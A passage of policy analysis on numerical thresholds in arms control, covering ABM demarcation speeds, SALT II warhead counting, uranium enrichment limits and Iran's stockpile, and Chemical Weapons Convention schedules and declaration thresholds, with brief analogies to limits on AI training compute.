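American officials already used a rough numerical screen called the "Foster Box". John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, had told the Senate in 1972 that a test was probably unrelated to strategic missiles if the target flew no faster than 2 km per second and was intercepted no higher than 40 km. A test outside these limits prompted a closer review but was not automatically a violation.

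The two governments wanted the new line for opposite reasons. The United States wanted to exclude its advanced theatre defences from the treaty, while Russia wanted to include those that might threaten its own missiles. The Congressional Research Service traces their positions and the compromise:

| | First American proposal | Russian proposal | Texts signed in 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum target speed | 5 km/s | 3 km/s | 5 km/s |
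| Maximum target range | None | 3,500 km | 3,500 km |
| Interceptor speed | No limit | Limit of 3 km/s | 3 km/s as a dividing line between two sets of rules |

The 5 km/s limit was about the peak speed of the Chinese missile and below that of modern strategic missiles, which reach at least 7 km/s. Under the American proposal, a defence would count as an ABM system only if it had destroyed a target faster than the limit. Russia objected that a defence might work against strategic missiles even if nobody had tested it against one. This is a serious objection to any definition based on a test record. The American answer would be that a government is unlikely to stake its survival on an untested defence, but a rival planning for the worst may not find that reassuring.

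The agreement covered slower and faster interceptors separately. Under the Standing Consultative Commission's *First Agreed Statement Relating to the Treaty* (1997), a land-, sea- or air-based defence automatically complied with the ban in Article VI if, in its tests, the interceptor never exceeded 3 km/s and the target stayed within both limits. If a party tested a type of missile "even once" against a ballistic target, that type counted as an interceptor in all its launches, so the party could not exceed the speed limit in other tests by calling them something else.

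Even the speed needed a definition, because it depends on the frame of reference. The Earth's surface moves at about 0.46 km/s at the equator, so a missile flying east there at 3 km/s relative to the ground moves at nearly 3.5 km/s in a frame that does not rotate with the Earth. The parties specified a frame fixed to the Earth. The rule on number formats in the draft by Scher and colleagues serves much the same purpose for FLOP.

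For faster interceptors, numerical limits only partly replaced judgement. The Standing Consultative Commission's *Second Agreed Statement Relating to the Treaty* (1997) applied the same limits to their targets and banned interceptors based in space. But staying within those limits did not prove that a faster system complied with the treaty, so each country still had to judge compliance for itself under the 1978 list. The American army's main theatre defence had an interceptor speed of about 2.8 km/s, just inside the automatic exemption, while the navy's options ranged from 4 to 4.8 km/s. Some Russian observers thought Washington would need Moscow's agreement before deploying these faster systems, but the Clinton administration disagreed.

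The United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed the texts on 26 September 1997, but the texts never entered into force. They depended on a separate memorandum making the four former Soviet republics parties to the ABM Treaty. Many in Congress opposed the memorandum because it might prolong the treaty. In *Letter to Congressional Leaders on the Memorandum of Understanding*, Clinton certified that the United States was not implementing it. The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in June 2002, so no real compliance dispute ever tested the numerical limits.

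### Counting warheads in SALT II

SALT II used test records to solve a different problem. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but the photograph does not show how many warheads the missile carries. The number mattered because a missile with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) can attack several places at once. The treaty limited each side to a combined total of 1,320 MIRVed missiles and bombers with cruise missiles. Within that total, it allowed no more than 1,200 MIRVed missiles, counted mostly by their launchers, and no more than 820 launchers for land-based MIRVed missiles.

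The parties therefore counted capability at the level of the type, in three steps:

1. If a country flight-tested a missile with two or more independently targetable warheads, every missile of that type counted as MIRVed, even if the country had also tested it with a single warhead.
2. If a launcher contained or launched such a missile, it counted as developed and tested for MIRVed missiles.
3. Every launcher of that type then counted towards the MIRV limits, except those used only for tests and training.

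At signing, three American and four Soviet missile types counted as MIRVed. SALT II also used the test record to cap the number of warheads on each missile. Neither side could put more warheads on an existing type of land-based missile than it had already tested on that type by 1 May 1979. Each side could build one new type of land-based missile with up to ten warheads, the highest number either side had tested on any such missile by that date. The cap for submarine missiles, set in the same way, was fourteen.

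SALT II treated the range of cruise missiles somewhat differently. A flight of more than 600 km proved that a type was long-range, but the lack of such a flight did not prove the opposite, because the treaty defined range by how far the missile could fly before its fuel ran out. The treaty defined MIRVed missiles by their flight tests, so a missile that could carry several warheads but had never flown with them did not count under the MIRV rule. This made the MIRV rule easier to apply, but it missed any capability that the missile's owner had not tested.

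The clearest case of overcounting concerned two Soviet missile fields, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk. The parties agreed to count every intercontinental missile launcher there toward the MIRV totals, whatever missile it held. The treaty gives no reason, but this special rule would have been unnecessary if every launcher there had already counted under the type rule. The fields therefore probably contained some launchers that held single-warhead missiles but looked too much like the others to tell apart. SALT II required launchers for MIRVed missiles to look different, but it exempted existing launchers and work already under way, so counting everything in these older fields was simpler.

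### Why both sides accepted overcounting

The signed texts give no reason why the parties were willing to count some weapons as more capable than they were, but undercounting could lead to a much larger error than overcounting. Suppose a country had 100 silos that could hold missiles with either one warhead or ten. If its rival assumed one warhead in each when there were ten, the rival would miss 900 warheads. If the parties counted all 100 as MIRVed when they were not, the owner would lose 100 places under the ceiling of 1,200.

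That loss was probably tolerable. The United States had declared 1,046 launchers for MIRVed missiles, 154 below the ceiling. A country could also avoid such losses in future by building launchers that looked different, or by never testing a particular missile with several warheads. The same rules applied to both countries and did not require either to admit foreign inspectors.

Overcounting also removed a source of disputes. If the parties had counted the missiles inside each silo, every maintenance visit might have looked like an attempt to swap one missile for another. Under the type rule, changing the missile did not change the count. Each side accepted some loss of accuracy so that the other could check the number.

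This worked only because the tests were hard to hide. The American Presidency Project text of SALT II bans hiding weapons from satellites and requires advance notice of intercontinental missile launches. It exempts single launches from test ranges or deployment areas if the missile stays within the country's own territory, so each side relied on its own sensors to detect those flights and count the warheads. Foreign radar can't track a training run, so a comparable record would have to come from inside the data centre.

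## Uranium enrichment levels as legal thresholds

Controls on uranium depend mostly on its enrichment level, which an inspector can measure in a sample without knowing the material's history or purpose. The missile rules in SALT II, by contrast, depended on what a weapon's owner had done in flight tests.

Natural uranium is mainly a mixture of two isotopes, which behave alike chemically but differ in mass. About 0.7% of the atoms are uranium-235, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Nearly all the rest are uranium-238, which cannot. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Modern plants feed uranium gas into centrifuges that spin at high speed. As the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation explains, the heavier uranium-238 moves to the outside, which leaves a higher concentration of uranium-235 behind. One centrifuge raises the concentration only slightly, so a plant links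 many of them into a cascade. The leftover uranium, which contains less uranium-235 than natural uranium does, is called tails.

The usual bands, which the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* sets out, divide uranium at 20%:

| Enrichment level | Name | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.7% | Natural uranium | Feed for enrichment plants, fuel for a few reactor types |
| Above 0.7% and below 20% | Low-enriched uranium | Power reactors (mostly 3–5%), many research reactors (just under 20%) |
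| 20% and above | Highly enriched uranium | Weapons, naval reactors, some research reactors |
| About 90% and above | Weapons-grade uranium | Weapons |

Weapons-grade uranium is a subset of highly enriched uranium, and the distinction has little legal effect. A state's obligations change at 20% enrichment, where uranium becomes highly enriched. "Weapons-grade" describes the enrichment that weapon designers prefer, but a bomb can use less enriched uranium if it uses more of it.

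### A treaty that does not define "manufacture"

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 obliges states without nuclear weapons not to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" them, but defines neither "manufacture" nor "nuclear weapon". That July William Foster, the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told senators that the United States would count building a prototype as manufacture. He said other work might also break the treaty if the facts showed that its purpose was to acquire a nuclear explosive. Enriching uranium or stockpiling it for a peaceful programme would not break the treaty, as long as the material was under safeguards. This was only the American interpretation, and it depended partly on the purpose of the work.

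The treaty works without a definition because Article III requires these states to accept safeguards, meaning accounting and inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), on all their peaceful nuclear material. Under the standard agreement, the agency's task is to detect the diversion of significant quantities of material to weapons "or for purposes unknown". Because of the last phrase, inspectors have to show only that material is missing, not where it went or what the state meant to do with it.

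The IAEA sorts nuclear material by how close it is to use in a weapon. Direct-use material, which includes plutonium and highly enriched uranium, can go into a nuclear explosive without further enrichment or transmutation (turning one element into another in a reactor). Low-enriched uranium is indirect-use material.

A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the IAEA cannot rule out someone making a nuclear explosive. People often mistake it for the minimum a bomb needs (Moore 2025, *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*). The figure allows for processing losses and is not a critical mass, which is the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction. The US Department of Energy makes different assumptions about the adversary and uses 4 kg for plutonium, while the IAEA uses 8 kg.

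Conversion time is the time a state would need to turn a material into the metal parts of a weapon, assuming that it already has the facilities and has finished all the non-nuclear parts. The agency uses it in setting how quickly inspectors should notice a diversion. For fresh uranium, the categories work out as follows:

| | Uranium at 20% or more | Uranium below 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Category | Direct use | Indirect use |
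| Significant quantity | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 |
| Conversion time | Days for metal, weeks for pure compounds | Three to twelve months |
| Usual goal for detection | Within a month | Within a year |

Crossing the line therefore has a large effect. A stock enriched to 19.75% contains a significant quantity once it reaches

$$\frac{75}{0.1975} \approx 380 \text{ kg of uranium},$$

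while at 20% the figure is 25/0.20, or 125 kg. Nothing in the physics changes threefold between those two levels. The agency needs a step somewhere, because it has to give each plant an inspection schedule. Money makes the steps hard to move. Moore estimates that halving the significant quantity for plutonium would require inspections about twice as often, from an agency that is chronically short of funds.

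### How inspectors measure a sample

An inspector can measure uranium's enrichment without opening its container. Uranium-235 emits gamma rays of about 186 kiloelectronvolts, and uranium is so dense that it absorbs most of the rays from its own interior. If the layer of uranium is thick enough, the detector registers only rays from the part nearest to it, so the count depends on the enrichment level and not on how much uranium lies behind. The inspector calibrates the detector on material of known enrichment and corrects for the rays absorbed by the container's wall.

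A laboratory can do better. Inspectors take a few grams, seal the sample and send it to the IAEA's laboratories at Seibersdorf, near Vienna. Chemists purify the uranium and put it into a mass spectrometer, which gives the atoms an electric charge and sends them through a magnetic field. The field bends the paths of the lighter atoms more, so the two isotopes arrive at different detectors. If $R$ is the number of uranium-235 atoms for each atom of uranium-238, then

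$$\text{enrichment level} \approx \frac{R}{1+R},$$

ignoring traces of other isotopes. A ratio of 0.25 gives 20%. The method is easily accurate enough to tell 19.75% from 20%, so a state that stays just below the line does not have to fear a wrong result. To find the quantity, inspectors weigh the containers.

Inspectors also wipe surfaces inside a plant with cotton cloths. Laboratories can analyse single particles from these cloths, which may reveal enrichment from months earlier. In January 2023, samples from Fordow, an Iranian plant that was then producing 60% uranium, contained particles enriched to 83.7%. Iran attributed them to unintended fluctuations. A few particles could show the enrichment level, but not whether anyone had meant to produce such material or had collected a useful amount of it.

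### Where the 20% line came from

The limit for low-enriched uranium came from US export policy. In 1954 the Eisenhower administration wanted to supply research reactors to other countries, and its National Security Council specified that their fuel should be "of less than weapons grade". The phrase had no official definition, so Lawrence Hafstad, director of reactor development at the US Atomic Energy Commission, wrote a memorandum to settle its meaning. Brown and Glaser trace the memorandum through the following decades in *On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium*.

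The mass needed for an explosive chain reaction rises steeply as enrichment falls, because uranium-238 impedes the reaction. At about 5%, by Hafstad's estimate, even an unlimited mass would barely support an explosion. Information from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory indicated that 10% enriched uranium was unsuitable for any practical weapon. Hafstad recommended treating uranium enriched up to 10% as safe in any amount. Between 10% and 20%, he recommended treating it as safe only if the total in any one country stayed below a cap that shrank as enrichment rose. At 20%, the cap was 31 kg. A country with that much might in theory make one small weapon, but doing so would "require the utmost ingenuity".

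The original rule set both an enrichment level and a quantity, and the physics supported a level of 10% at least as well as 20%. Hafstad allowed the higher level for the sake of the reactors. Fuel at 20% needed only about 20–25% more uranium-235 than the weapons-grade fuel in American reactors, an increase that would not greatly reduce performance or raise costs.

The cap on mass soon became unworkable. Hafstad had expected customers to want very small reactors, but American companies sold larger ones that typically held 20–30 kg of 20% uranium in the core. One refuelling could put a country over the cap. In 1958 the United States also gave up the 20% limit and began to export weapons-grade fuel, almost 18 tonnes of it by 1978. When it started to develop low-enriched replacements that year, it restored the 20% limit but not the cap, which Brown and Glaser conclude was "quickly abandoned and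 later forgotten". A 1980 international study called 20% a "fully adequate" barrier to use in weapons.

American domestic rules developed similarly. *The weapons potential of high-assay low-enriched uranium* (Kemp, Lyman and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Atomic Energy Commission came to exempt uranium enriched below 20% from its security rules, whatever the quantity, and that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept this threshold in 1979. The reasons remain classified, but one likely factor is that few reactors used such fuel and none of them held much.

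The 20% limit also had a better justification than habit. Uranium-238 turns into plutonium inside a reactor, so fuel with less uranium-235 tends to leave more plutonium behind. *About the Enrichment Limit for Research Reactor Conversion* (Glaser, 2005) reviews the argument that enrichment just under 20% minimises the overall risk from a research reactor's material. That argument does not automatically extend to power reactors, which contain far more fuel.

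### The dispute over fuel just under 20%

Many designs for new power reactors use high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), the upper part of the low-enriched range. Sources disagree on its lower boundary, which Kemp and colleagues put at 10% enrichment and the American Nuclear Society (2024) at 5%. Most designers want 19.75%, which is as close to the legal threshold as they can safely get.

Kemp and colleagues argue that the threshold is too high. From published data, they estimate that uranium enriched above about 12% could make a practical weapon. At 19.75%, they estimate that between several hundred kilograms and about a tonne could produce an explosion at least as large as the Hiroshima bomb's. Some proposed reactors would hold that much in a single core. They cite J. Carson Mark, who long led the theoretical division at Los Alamos and told Congress in 1984 that uranium was usable in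 weapons down to 10% enrichment. They want American weapons laboratories to review the question, and they expect a limit of 10–12% for power reactor fuel. If higher enrichments remain in use, they want large quantities protected against theft as strictly as highly enriched uranium is.

Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, reply that the estimate applies a simple formula outside the range where it is known to work. They also quote Mark more fully. He said that such a weapon was possible to imagine "on paper" but that the penalties were "quite tremendous", and he warned against sorting uranium into black and white categories. Their main objection is to the claim by Kemp and colleagues that a lower limit would have modest economic consequences, which takes up one sentence and is supported by a workshop report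 on very small reactors. Cosgrove and Read point out that fast reactors need a higher concentration of fissile material and could not run on uranium enriched to less than 12%. Their operators might turn to plutonium instead, which would be little or no improvement.

The American Nuclear Society objects to the United States changing an international enrichment threshold by itself, and says research reactors have used HALEU for more than 60 years without evidence of diversion. It also calls the claim that countries with this fuel would be "only days away from a bomb" inflammatory and unsupported. That criticism seems fair, since the IAEA's shortest conversion times assume a state has already built everything else a bomb requires.

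The participants in this exchange disagree about how hard it would be to build a weapon from uranium enriched to less than 20%, which outsiders cannot settle without classified data, and about how much difficulty is enough. None of them argues that uranium suddenly becomes usable at 20%. The history supports Kemp and colleagues on one point. The 20% line was originally safe only together with a limit of 31 kg, and the society's 60-year record comes from reactors that mostly held modest amounts, so it provides less evidence about a power reactor with several tonnes. Stricter protection for large quantities would restore something like the forgotten quantity limit in Hafstad's rule, and the case for it is stronger than the case for banning fuel above 12%.

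The form of the fuel also affects how hard it is to steal a given amount of uranium, which an enrichment level doesn't measure. Some designs seal the uranium in tiny coated particles inside graphite balls. *Reducing Proliferation Risks with High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium Fuels* calculates that a thief would need about 150,000 of these balls, roughly two years' supply for a reactor, to obtain a tonne of uranium.

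The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons and non-proliferation, responded in January 2025. In *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby Issues Statement on Understanding and Assessing the Risks*, Hruby (2025) accepted that reactor type, quantity and fuel form matter alongside enrichment, and said the agency was finalising plans for a study by the National Academies. The 20% line has stayed in place. In July 2026 NNSA's *DNN Sentinel* (2026) described the agency's work diluting surplus highly enriched uranium into HALEU for industry.

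### Most of the work comes before the line

A state that has an enrichment plant can also approach the 20% line from below, and by the time it gets there it has done most of the enrichment needed to reach 90%. About 7 of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium are uranium-235. To reach 4%, a plant has to remove about 825 of the other atoms. Reaching 20% takes the removal of about 140 more, and reaching 90% only about another 27.

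Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). Suppose a plant takes in $F$ kilograms of feed and turns out $P$ kilograms of product and $W$ kilograms of tails, with enrichment levels $x_F$, $x_P$ and $x_W$. Since no uranium disappears,

$$F = P\,\frac{x_P - x_W}{x_F - x_W}, \qquad W = F - P.$$

The work is then

$$\text{SWU} = P\,V(x_P) + W\,V(x_W) - F\,V(x_F), \qquad V(x) = (2x-1)\ln\frac{x}{1-x}.$$

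The function $V$ assigns a value to uranium at each enrichment level. This value is zero for an even mixture and grows as the mixture gets purer in either direction, so the formula gives the value the plant adds by separating the isotopes.

Take a plant that makes 1 kg of 90% uranium in four steps. It starts from natural uranium at 0.711% and discards tails at 0.3% in the first step. The later steps leave tails at the natural level, which go back to the beginning as feed. The values needed are:

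| Level | 0.3% | 0.711% | 4% | 20% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $V$ | 5.771 | 4.869 | 2.924 | 0.832 | 0.081 | 1.758 |

The amount of 4% uranium that the later steps require is

$$\frac{0.90 - 0.00711}{0.04 - 0.00711} \approx 27.15 \text{ kg}.$$

Making each kilogram of it takes 9.00 kg of natural uranium and leaves 8.00 kg of tails, so the work per kilogram is

$$2.924 + 8.00 \times 5.771 - 9.00 \times 4.869 \approx 5.28 \text{ SWU},$$

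and 27.15 kg takes about 143 SWU. The second step turns this into 4.63 kg at 20% and leaves 22.52 kg of tails:

$$4.63 \times 0.832 + 22.52 \times 4.869 - 27.15 \times 2.924 \approx 34.1 \text{ SWU}.$$

The last two steps follow in the same way:

| Step | Uranium in | Uranium out | Work | Share of total work done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711% to 4% | 244.4 kg | 27.15 kg | 143.2 SWU | 74% |
| 4% to 20% | 27.15 kg | 4.63 kg | 34.1 SWU | 92% |
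| 20% to 60% | 4.63 kg | 1.51 kg | 11.5 SWU | 98% |
| 60% to 90% | 1.51 kg | 1.00 kg | 4.1 SWU | 100% |

The total is about 193 SWU, the same as the formula gives for going from natural uranium to 90% in one step. A different tails assay would shift the percentages somewhat, and a real plant may lose time rearranging its cascades between steps, but the pattern holds. Producing ordinary power reactor fuel takes about three-quarters of the work needed to reach 90%, and reaching the 20% line takes more than nine-tenths.

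A legal threshold can therefore come after most of the enrichment work is done. The 20% line marks roughly where uranium becomes usable in a weapon. That makes sense for a country that buys its fuel abroad and cannot enrich it further, but it gives little warning if the country has its own centrifuges. Producing one significant quantity at 90% enrichment, about 27.8 kg of uranium, takes about 5,360 separative work units (SWU) starting from natural uranium, but only about 430 starting from 20%.

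### Iran: a limit on level and quantity

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six other powers set its limits much earlier on the path to a weapon. Iran agreed that for fifteen years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and keep no more than 300 kg of it, measured as uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges use, or the equivalent in other forms. That much hexafluoride contains about 203 kg of uranium. At 3.67% enrichment, 7.4 kg of this is uranium-235, less than a third of the 25 kg in a significant quantity.

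The cap on enrichment level would have achieved little alone. By the formula above, enriching uranium to 3.67% takes about 73% of the work needed to reach 90%, so without the cap on quantity Iran could have accumulated tonnes of material most of the way to weapons grade. The deal also limited the rate of work by allowing only 5,060 operating centrifuges at Natanz, the main plant. Even using the permitted stock, Iran would have needed about 4,400 SWU to produce one significant quantity at 90%. Each centrifuge of that model provides a little under one SWU a year, so this would have taken about a year, the margin American negotiators wanted.

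Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018. Iran passed both limits in July 2019, reaching 4.5%, according to Live Science's *Here's What It Really Means That Iran Enriched Uranium to 4.5%*. Live Science's *Iran is enriching uranium to 20%. What does that mean?* reported that Iran began enriching to 20% at Fordow in January 2021. Iran began enriching to 60% that April.

Iran's 60% uranium exposed a gap in the IAEA's categories, which have no threshold above 20%. The IAEA classes uranium at both 20% and 60% as "direct use" material, with the same significant quantity and detection goal. Yet producing a kilogram of 90% uranium from 60% material takes only about a quarter of the enrichment work needed from 20% material. The NPT did not forbid enrichment to 60% either. Iran declared the material, and inspectors measured it and reported the amounts every few months. Governments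 hardly disputed what material Iran had, but they argued over what it intended and how to respond.

That changed in June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. The IAEA's estimate of the 60% stock on the day the attacks began was 440.9 kg. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* repeats the agency's yardstick that this would be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further, which follows from the significant quantity:

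$$\frac{440.9 \times 0.60}{25} \approx 10.6.$$

Enriching one weapon's worth of it to 90% would take about 114 SWU, 2% of the work needed when starting from natural uranium, so even a small plant would be enough. Iranian officials have said that the damage has stopped the country from enriching uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

Inspectors cannot check this because Iran has not let them return to the bombed sites. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that their only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power station. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, but Iran had declared a fourth, at Isfahan, the day before the strikes began. The agency still does not know exactly where that plant is or whether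 it holds nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency and Western governments believe that most of the 60% stock survived, but EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) notes that the agency cannot establish its present size, composition or location. The UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), a joint statement with its allies, adds that the agency cannot verify that Iran has not diverted any nuclear material. Any laboratory could apply the legal definition to a sample, but the definition has been of little use because inspectors cannot collect one.

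Negotiators have continued to work with the same two variables. In June 2026, American officials read journalists a draft memorandum under which Iran would at minimum dilute its enriched uranium (AP, *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions*, 2026). In November, Qatar and Pakistan proposed restoring the 3.67% limit, according to an Al Arabiya report relayed by the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*US, Iran Nearing Preliminary Nuclear Deal*, 2026). By 21 November, the talks had reportedly stalled over the stockpile (Webindia123, *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict*, 2026).

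Dilution would help, but it would not bring back the limits of 2015. Mixing 440.9 kg of 60% uranium with natural uranium until it reached 3.67% would produce

$$440.9 \times \frac{0.60 - 0.00711}{0.0367 - 0.00711} \approx 8{,}800 \text{ kg},$$

more than forty times the old limit on quantity. The work needed for each kilogram of 90% uranium would rise from about 4 SWU to 52, but the uranium-235 would all still be there. To meet the old cap as well, Iran would have to sell the diluted uranium, send it abroad or use it up as fuel. The secretary of its Supreme National Security Council has ruled out transferring enriched uranium to another country, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

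## The Chemical Weapons Convention: purpose, production and precursors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and entered into force on 29 April 1997, defines a chemical weapon mainly by its purpose, because no measurement separates chemical weapons from ordinary chemicals the way enrichment level lets inspectors sort uranium. Phosgene, for example, killed soldiers in the First World War, and factories now make large quantities of it as a raw material for plastics. The convention's 193 member states have agreed not to develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees compliance.

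### The general purpose criterion

Article II of the Convention defines chemical weapons as the following, "together or separately": toxic chemicals and their precursors, munitions specifically designed to cause harm through the toxicity of those chemicals, and equipment specifically designed for use with such munitions. An empty shell designed to spread nerve agent is therefore a chemical weapon, and so is a drum of nerve agent.

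The Convention's clause on toxic chemicals had to allow for industrial uses. Under its general purpose criterion, every toxic chemical is a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". The permitted purposes are industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful uses; protection against toxic chemicals; military uses that don't depend on toxicity; and law enforcement, including riot control.

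The owner's intention to use a chemical for a permitted purpose is therefore necessary but not sufficient. Suppose a defence laboratory holds nerve agent and says it is for testing gas masks, which is a permitted purpose. A few grams would be consistent with that purpose, but five tonnes would be too much, even if the staff meant to test masks with all of it. If the state instead described the nerve agent as a pesticide for farmers, the type of chemical would be inconsistent with the stated purpose, because nobody uses nerve agent in farming.

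The Convention defines "toxic chemical" by capability. The term covers any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to humans or animals through its chemical action on life processes, whatever its origin or method of production. The definition sets no minimum toxicity, so it includes many ordinary products and any poison invented in future. It does not cover chemicals that harm only plants. *Fundamental Provisions*, from National Authority CWC, the Indian body that implements the Convention, notes that this excludes herbicides, although the preamble recognises a separate prohibition on using them in war.

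A precursor is any reactant used to make a toxic chemical, "at any stage" and "by whatever method". "At any stage" covers the raw materials at the start of a long synthesis as well as the last ingredient. "By whatever method" prevents a state from avoiding the rule by inventing a new production route. On its own the definition would be far too broad, since the early stages of many syntheses use common acids, alcohols and salts. In practice, the exception for permitted purposes excludes nearly all of these, so the drafters could write a definition with no gaps.

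### Three things a plant can do to a chemical

Article II ends by defining three activities. "Production" of a chemical means its formation through chemical reaction. "Processing" is a physical step, such as blending, extraction or purification, that does not convert the chemical into another one. "Consumption" is its conversion into another chemical through a reaction. A reaction that turns one chemical into another therefore counts as both consumption of the first and production of the second.

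These definitions describe what happens to the molecules, so an inspector can apply them without asking what the plant is for. The weight-change test for AI training also defines an activity by its physical process. The Convention's process definitions apply only to Article VI, which governs declarations and inspections of peaceful industry. The drafters used them to decide what companies have to report, while what the treaty forbids depends on purpose.

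### An open prohibition and closed lists

The general purpose criterion does not help inspectors choose which of the world's chemical plants to visit, so the Convention has an Annex on Chemicals with three lists, called Schedules. OPCW's annotated version, *The “Science for Diplomats” Annex on Chemicals* (2019), includes the Convention's statement that the Schedules do not define chemical weapons. Chlorine, which water companies use as a disinfectant, is not on any Schedule, but a bomb designed to spread it is still a chemical weapon.

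A chemical belongs on Schedule 1 if it has little or no permitted use and is a known weapon, closely resembles one or could readily serve as one. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that also pose a risk but that industry may make in bulk. Each Schedule has a part A for toxic chemicals and a part B for precursors.

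Many entries describe a family of molecules rather than a single substance, which makes it harder to escape the list by changing a few atoms. The first entry on Schedule 1, for example, covers sarin, soman and related molecules whose structures fall within stated limits. According to National Authority CWC's *Handbook on Chemicals*, the OPCW's handbook includes 2,236 scheduled chemicals that states declared between 1997 and the end of 2023. A family can also include chemicals that don't threaten the treaty's aims, so the drafters exempted a few by name, including the pesticide fonofos. SALT II had treated the Tupolev-142 in much the same way.

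A site has to declare its work if it exceeds these annual quantities:

| Category | Examples | Threshold for declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, mustard gas, ricin | 100 g produced for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes, or any amount for protective purposes |
| Schedule 2A, marked with an asterisk | BZ, an incapacitating agent | 1 kg produced, processed or consumed |
| Rest of Schedule 2A | Amiton, PFIB | 100 kg produced, processed or consumed |
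| Schedule 2B | Thiodiglycol, dimethyl methylphosphonate | 1 tonne produced, processed or consumed |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes produced |
| Unscheduled organic chemicals | Most other carbon compounds | 200 tonnes produced by synthesis across the site |
| Unscheduled organic chemicals containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | Many pesticides | 30 tonnes of one chemical produced by synthesis in a plant |

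Schedule 1 chemicals are also subject to caps. Each state may have one "single small-scale facility" for these chemicals, and any other facility may make no more than 10 kg a year. Schedules 2 and 3 have no such caps, so a company may produce as much as its permitted purposes require, as long as it reports the work. The UK government's *Annual past electronic declaration for Schedule 2 chemicals* (2025) explains that the declaration thresholds for Schedule 2 are one-tenth of the levels at which the OPCW may inspect, so a company must declare its activity well before it becomes subject to inspection.

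### One site under the thresholds

Suppose a site produces 8 tonnes a year of dimethyl methylphosphonate, a flame retardant that is also a Schedule 2B precursor. The site has to declare this production because it exceeds 1 tonne, but the amount is below the 10-tonne threshold for inspection. If production rose to 12 tonnes, the OPCW could send inspectors.

The site also buys 50 tonnes of triethanolamine, a Schedule 3 chemical common in cosmetics, and blends it into the weedkiller. Sites must declare a Schedule 3 chemical only if they produce it, so the company that made the 50 tonnes has to declare them. Blending is processing, so the site that makes the weedkiller does not have to declare the triethanolamine.

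The weedkiller itself is an unscheduled organic chemical without phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine. One plant on the site makes 120 tonnes of an intermediate, also an unscheduled organic chemical, and a second plant turns this into 110 tonnes of weedkiller. Under OPCW's *Understandings in Relation to Part IX of the Verification Annex* (1997), an intermediate counts if another plant on the site uses it. The total is

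$$120 + 110 = 230 \text{ tonnes},$$

which is above the threshold of 200. If a single plant carried out both steps, only the final 110 tonnes would count, and the site would not have to declare them. The chemistry and the output are identical in the two cases. The result depends on where one plant ends and the next begins, so the Convention also has to define "plant", as a relatively self-contained area, structure or building. A limit on training compute would need a similar rule for adding up successive runs.

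### How dilute a mixture has to be

The thresholds refer to quantities of a chemical, but many industrial products are mixtures. The Convention generally requires no declaration of mixtures with a low concentration of a Schedule 2 chemical, unless the chemical's total weight and the ease of recovering it pose a risk. It left the definition of a low concentration to the Conference of the States Parties, the regular meeting of all members (OPCW, *Guidelines for Provisions Regarding Scheduled Chemicals in Low Concentrations*, 1999).

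In May 2000, the Conference set a concentration limit of 30% for Schedule 2B and Schedule 3 chemicals. OPCW's *Guidelines Regarding Low Concentration Limits for Declarations* (2000) exempts mixtures at or below that limit from declaration, whatever their quantity. A customer who buys the flame retardant diluted to 20% therefore has nothing to declare. Neither does a company that handles 1,000 tonnes of a 30% mixture, although the mixture contains 300 tonnes of a scheduled precursor, which is 300 times the usual threshold.

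The rule for the toxic chemicals in Schedule 2A took much longer. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board studied the question at the Conference's request and reported in 2001, but states did not agree on a rule until December 2009. The OPCW's *Guidelines Regarding Low-Concentration Limits for Declarations of Schedule 2A and 2A* Chemicals* (2009) exempts mixtures containing 1% or less, and those containing between 1% and 10% if the annual amount of the chemical stays below the inspection level. The second exemption combines a concentration limit with a quantity limit, as Hafstad's rule for reactor fuel did.

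National law then delayed the rule further in the United States, which kept its earlier limit of 30% until July 2023, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (2023) lowered it to 10%. The limit could not go lower because a 1998 American law forbids routine inspection or reporting requirements for mixtures containing less than 10% of the relevant chemical. For example, a plant might produce 2 tonnes a year of PFIB, a toxic by-product of making certain fluorine compounds, in waste that contains 5% PFIB. The OPCW guidelines require a declaration because this exceeds the inspection level of 1 tonne, but the American regulation does not.

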